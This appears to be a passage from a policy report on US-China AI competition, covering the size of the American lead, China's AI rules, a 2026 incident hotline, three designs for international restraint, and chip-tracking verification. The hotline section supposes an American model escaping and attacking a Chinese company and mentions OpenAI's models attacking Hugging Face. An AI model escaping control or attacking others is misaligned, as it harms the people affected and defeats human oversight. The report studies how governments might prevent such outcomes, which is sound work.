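Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, because Chinese developers can read American research and train their models on the outputs of American models. If a share c of Chinese progress depends on American progress, an American slowdown also slows China, so the gap closes at a rate of (1 − c)(1 − v) and the slowdown gains M/(1 − c) months. With a six-month lead, it would gain a year if half of Chinese progress came from copying. Nobody has measured that share, but any copying means that a slowdown gains more time than the simple calculation suggests.

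Theft has the opposite effect, because a thief who takes the weights of the best model catches up with it at once. Miles Brundage writes in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that leading companies are far from able to stop sophisticated state attackers. After a theft, the main limit on the thief would be the computing power available to adapt and run the model. Hendrycks and colleagues consider security against a superpower implausible. They note that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that removing them would drive talent abroad.

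If spies can steal a model's weights, a company that finishes a model and holds it in reserve risks having them stolen while it waits. If the company delays training instead, it has no new weights to steal, though its research methods can still leak.

Export controls on AI chips are meant to slow China directly. If they cut China's speed to three-quarters of normal and the United States went at half speed, a six-month US lead would last 24 months and allow 12 months of delay. If the United States slowed only as much as the controls slowed China, the lead would never run out. On this reasoning, export controls can let the United States slow down for longer without losing its lead.

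These speeds are hypothetical, and China may not stay dependent on American chips. According to Fudan University, Trump said in May 2026 that China had not approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips because "they want to develop their own". If China chooses to stop using American chips, the United States has less to withhold. Brundage adds that a separate Chinese supply chain could make chips harder to track and weaken the incentive to negotiate. The controls may therefore gain time now but make a later agreement harder to verify.

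Many safeguards don't reduce the lead over rival states. Better security for model weights protects it, and classifiers that screen customers' requests have little effect on research inside the company. Fear of China can even be a reason to restrict a model. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

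### How large the lead is

In late 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up. A lead like this can change a lot in a year.

China's GLM-5.3 offers a more recent comparison. In October 2026, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. At that point, China was about eight months behind Anthropic's private work on this skill but only four months behind its public release. Comparing public models therefore understates the American lead when companies hold back their best models. One skill is also a narrow basis for judging a country's position. The gap in automated AI research, which would matter most in a race to superintelligence, could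 be quite different.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a lead of even a few months could be an important advantage if progress at the leading companies speeds up. Faster progress would therefore make the same lead more useful for safety work, but also harder to give up.

### China's rules and stated positions

China began regulating AI before the United States had any frontier law, although the argument for racing often assumes that China will accept no restraint. China's main rules cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, and RAND noted in January 2025 that all three require some form of incident reporting. The rules on generative AI also require a security assessment before the launch of services that could influence public opinion. The Chinese government can therefore hold back a release, a power that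 Congress has not given the US government. However, these rules mainly govern the content that reaches the public through AI, and they set no capability thresholds for weapons or automated research like those in American companies' frameworks.

Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, also signed the Seoul pledge, but outsiders have as little power to hold the company to it as they do the American signatories.

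Chinese leaders have endorsed some limits on AI in principle. In 2024 President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). After Trump visited Beijing in May, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that the two countries needed to work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). China did not offer to slow AI development in any of these statements.

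The two governments also began with different ideas of what to discuss. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors, while China preferred technical talks to political ones, Quartz (2026) reports. RAND considers technical talks riskier for the United States, because safety techniques can also improve a model. For instance, a test of whether a model can hack could help a developer train it to hack. RAND suggests starting with subjects such as incident reporting, risk management and if-then commitments.

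RAND's precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival is the permissive action link, a device that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and years of earlier contact between experts made that easier. A lack of such contact later hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. American officials also feared that safer controls would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Similarly, an army that trusts an AI model more may give it more dangerous work.

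### The incident hotline

Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced the first concrete steps. Both governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another meeting planned for November.

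*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and China's State Council calling it an "AI Dialogue". The quoted passages commit the two countries to a communication channel, but they don't define what counts as an incident or require either side to report one.

A hotline could stop an accident from becoming a conflict without slowing AI development. Suppose an American model escaped and attacked a Chinese company, as OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Beijing might reasonably take this for an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But a government can pass on only what it knows, so the hotline won't be much use in a crisis unless domestic incident reporting is faster than California's usual 15-day limit.

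Brundage worries that even a working hotline could be too slow for a "flash war", in which automated military systems escalate before people understand what is happening. He also notes that the nuclear powers set up hotlines only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It would be better to agree on an AI hotline before a comparable crisis.

The follow-up has been vague. On 11 November, Bessent said that Washington hoped to set up a channel with China for sharing risk notifications and to exchange standards for testing models, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a report by the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网). This suggests that the channel announced in September was not yet fully working. Eight days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third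 Summit* (2026). The report does not describe the guardrails, and adds that Washington had tightened its chip export controls just before the meeting.

Shared testing standards would probably be the more useful result. Two countries cannot agree to act when a model becomes dangerous unless they measure the danger in roughly the same way.

### Three designs for international restraint

Proposals for stronger measures differ in what would trigger action and what states would do next. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which campaigners proposed in late 2024, is an if-then commitment between countries. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead propose halting progress towards superintelligence before anyone observes a dangerous capability. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage to deter states.

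| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | MIRI's agreement | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | National AI safety institutes judge that AI is too close to escaping human control | None, since the limits apply from the start | A state makes a bid for dominance through AI or risks losing control of it |
| Obligation | Halt potentially unsafe training | Ban the largest training runs and restrict research | No treaty duty, but a state that goes ahead can expect sabotage |
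| Verification | Signatories check each other, by unspecified means | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews and whistleblowers | Spying, with inspections where states agree to them |
| Cost of acting too late | A model may already be beyond control | Better algorithms may make small training runs dangerous | A rival may already dominate, or have lost control |
| Cost of acting needlessly | General-purpose AI stops improving until developers prove it safe | The world may go without better AI for decades | States attack a harmless project and perhaps start a war |

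The conditional treaty would slow AI development the least at first, because existing models and specialised AI could continue as before. After the trigger, a developer could still build more general AI if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 percent a year, a limit borrowed from nuclear reactors. No track record could establish that, because a regulator would need about 150,000 years of operation without a failure, in total across independent systems, to be 95 percent confident. Developers would have to rely on theoretical arguments instead, and nobody yet has one that is strong enough. The treaty would therefore work much like a halt once the institutes triggered it.

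The proposal's trigger is its least certain part. A sceptical reader summed the proposal up as racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop. Governments would have to agree that the moment to stop had come just when their own developers were close to something very valuable.

Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by applying limits in advance. They would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The ban would cover training a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The United States and China would lead a coalition and use incentives and sanctions to press other countries to join. If a project still threatened to build superintelligence, members could disrupt it.

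The proposal also restricts research, because better algorithms would weaken these limits just as they weaken California's. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, then after a little over four years developers could train a model as capable as a banned one with too little computing to trigger even monitoring. A single breakthrough can also save years. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, did so by cutting the computing needed about sevenfold.

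Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI, give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and give governments powers they could abuse. They think superintelligence controlled by a few people would threaten freedom more than those powers would. They also acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist, and propose building up to the agreement in stages.

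A halt that began now might also need more intrusive controls than they described in 2025. Their design concentrates on training, but they warn that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control how people use it. Anthropic may already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that either kind of pause would hold. Armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They argue that rivals will restrain each other anyway, because no great power will tolerate another seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A threatened state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as making training runs fail.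 It could then move on to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

This scheme needs no treaty, but of the three designs it handles a doubtful test result worst. It depends on a threshold for action that a foreign intelligence service would have to apply. Anthropic has found it hard to say when its own research has become dangerously automated, even with full access to its own staff and models. An intelligence service would know much less and might have to decide in weeks. If it waited too long, deterrence would fail, and if it acted on a false alarm, it could destroy a harmless project and start a war.

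The fear of losing a nuclear deterrent to a rival's AI may also be exaggerated. In the same collection as Brundage, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A nuclear power that falls behind in AI could still destroy an attacker's cities, so it has less reason to launch a desperate attack on a rival's data centres. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe, so a state that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent may still strike first.

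MIRI's plan also gives force some role, but it would be used to back up agreed limits. Brundage considers this distinction critical. A state that knows the limits can stay within them without having to guess what its rival will tolerate, as it would under an undefined threat of sabotage.

A narrower agreement looks more achievable than any of the three. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that countries prohibit the release of open-weight models with the skills of an expert virologist. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains if terrorists can download such a model, and the rule would not require either to stop its own research. It would need China's cooperation in particular, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. A violation would be public but impossible to undo, so developers would have to test their models and notify the other side before release.

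### What inspectors can verify

Chips are the easiest part of frontier AI to monitor. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and large data centres are expensive, use a lot of electricity and are visible from space. Inspectors could count chips, seal them, watch them with tamper-evident cameras and compare the total with sales records. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that chips also use signal delays to determine which country they are in, and stop working if someone moves them without permission.

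Such checks would have to be very thorough. Suppose a country has a million chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, and inspectors can account for 99 percent of them. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the missing 10,000 could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, MIRI's threshold, in about three days. A run of 10²⁶, California's threshold, would take them nearly ten months. The inspectors might therefore enforce a limit at California's threshold fairly well and still fail completely to enforce one at MIRI's.

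This is why Scher and colleagues want to find existing chips as well as track new ones, and to ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At the same speed, 16 chips would need about five years to complete a banned run, but under three weeks to pass the lower threshold for monitoring.

A chip's location does not show what it is being used for. Brundage doubts that outside signals alone could distinguish civilian from military computing, and a country can also rent chips abroad. He is more hopeful about hardware that confirms certain facts about a computation without revealing the rest, and about "compute accounting", in which a country shows how it used most of its computing power, leaving little unexplained. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect secret code and report only whether it broke the rules. These methods need more development,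 and each side would have to trust the hardware or the AI inspector.

Ideas are the hardest to monitor. A researcher can test a better training method on a few chips, memorise it and leave the building. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. These measures might expose a large secret programme, but they could miss a small team, and many people would object to governments watching scientists this way.

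If-then commitments are particularly hard to verify between rivals. An inspector has to test an unreleased model to check the "if" and examine the security that protects it to check the "then", which would reveal information useful to a spy. The size of a training run is a cruder guide to danger, but a foreign inspector could check a limit on it while learning far less. The first agreement that two hostile states could trust may therefore delay more harmless models than a company's own policy would.

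### Whether a faster race would be safer

In the 2025 collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage reach opposite conclusions about speed. Kreps defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields. Brundage avoids relying on the term but expects systems that would meet almost any reasonable definition of it.

Kreps, a political scientist, argues that uncertainty about AI is more dangerous than AI's power. When states cannot see what a rival has or what it intends, they assume the worst and arm themselves, which alarms the rival. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A long approach to AGI could produce a similar period of suspicion. Faster development would shorten it, provided rivals could follow each other's progress through published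 tests and measures of computing power. Once AGI existed, leaders could use it to simulate a crisis and see how an adversary might interpret their next move.

Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed itself causes the danger. Companies in a close race cut corners. He notes that they once held finished models for many months before release, but by 2025 typically gave outside testers only days or weeks. Governments will face the same pressure when they adopt AI for military use. He expects this pressure to make crises likely, including accidental wars, pre-emptive attacks, AI-assisted terrorism and loss of control. He wants common safety standards, ways to verify them, and rewards and penalties to make states comply.

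Much of the disagreement is about when AGI will arrive. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Doubling the pace of development would remove ten years of suspicion if AGI were 20 years away, but only one year if it were two years away, and safety work that is already short of time would lose that year. Given the rate of progress that METR has measured, Brundage's date looks much closer to the truth, and on that timetable Kreps's argument for acceleration loses most of its force.

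They also differ on whether rivals in a race could see what the others are doing. Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. In the United States, companies publish risk reports but redact much of the evidence. Chinese officials reading those reports would learn something about American capabilities, though not enough to rule out a surprise.

The evidence on cutting corners, including the security lapses at OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly supports Brundage. But both companies later gave up some speed while competitors kept going, so competition does not make restraint impossible. Whether states would do the same is harder to judge, because no government has yet held back its own frontier AI for safety.

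Kreps and Brundage agree that governments should track computing power and develop ways to confirm what rivals are building. Those measures would reduce the suspicion that worries Kreps, and the United States and China would need them before they could agree to the slower pace that Brundage's argument favours.
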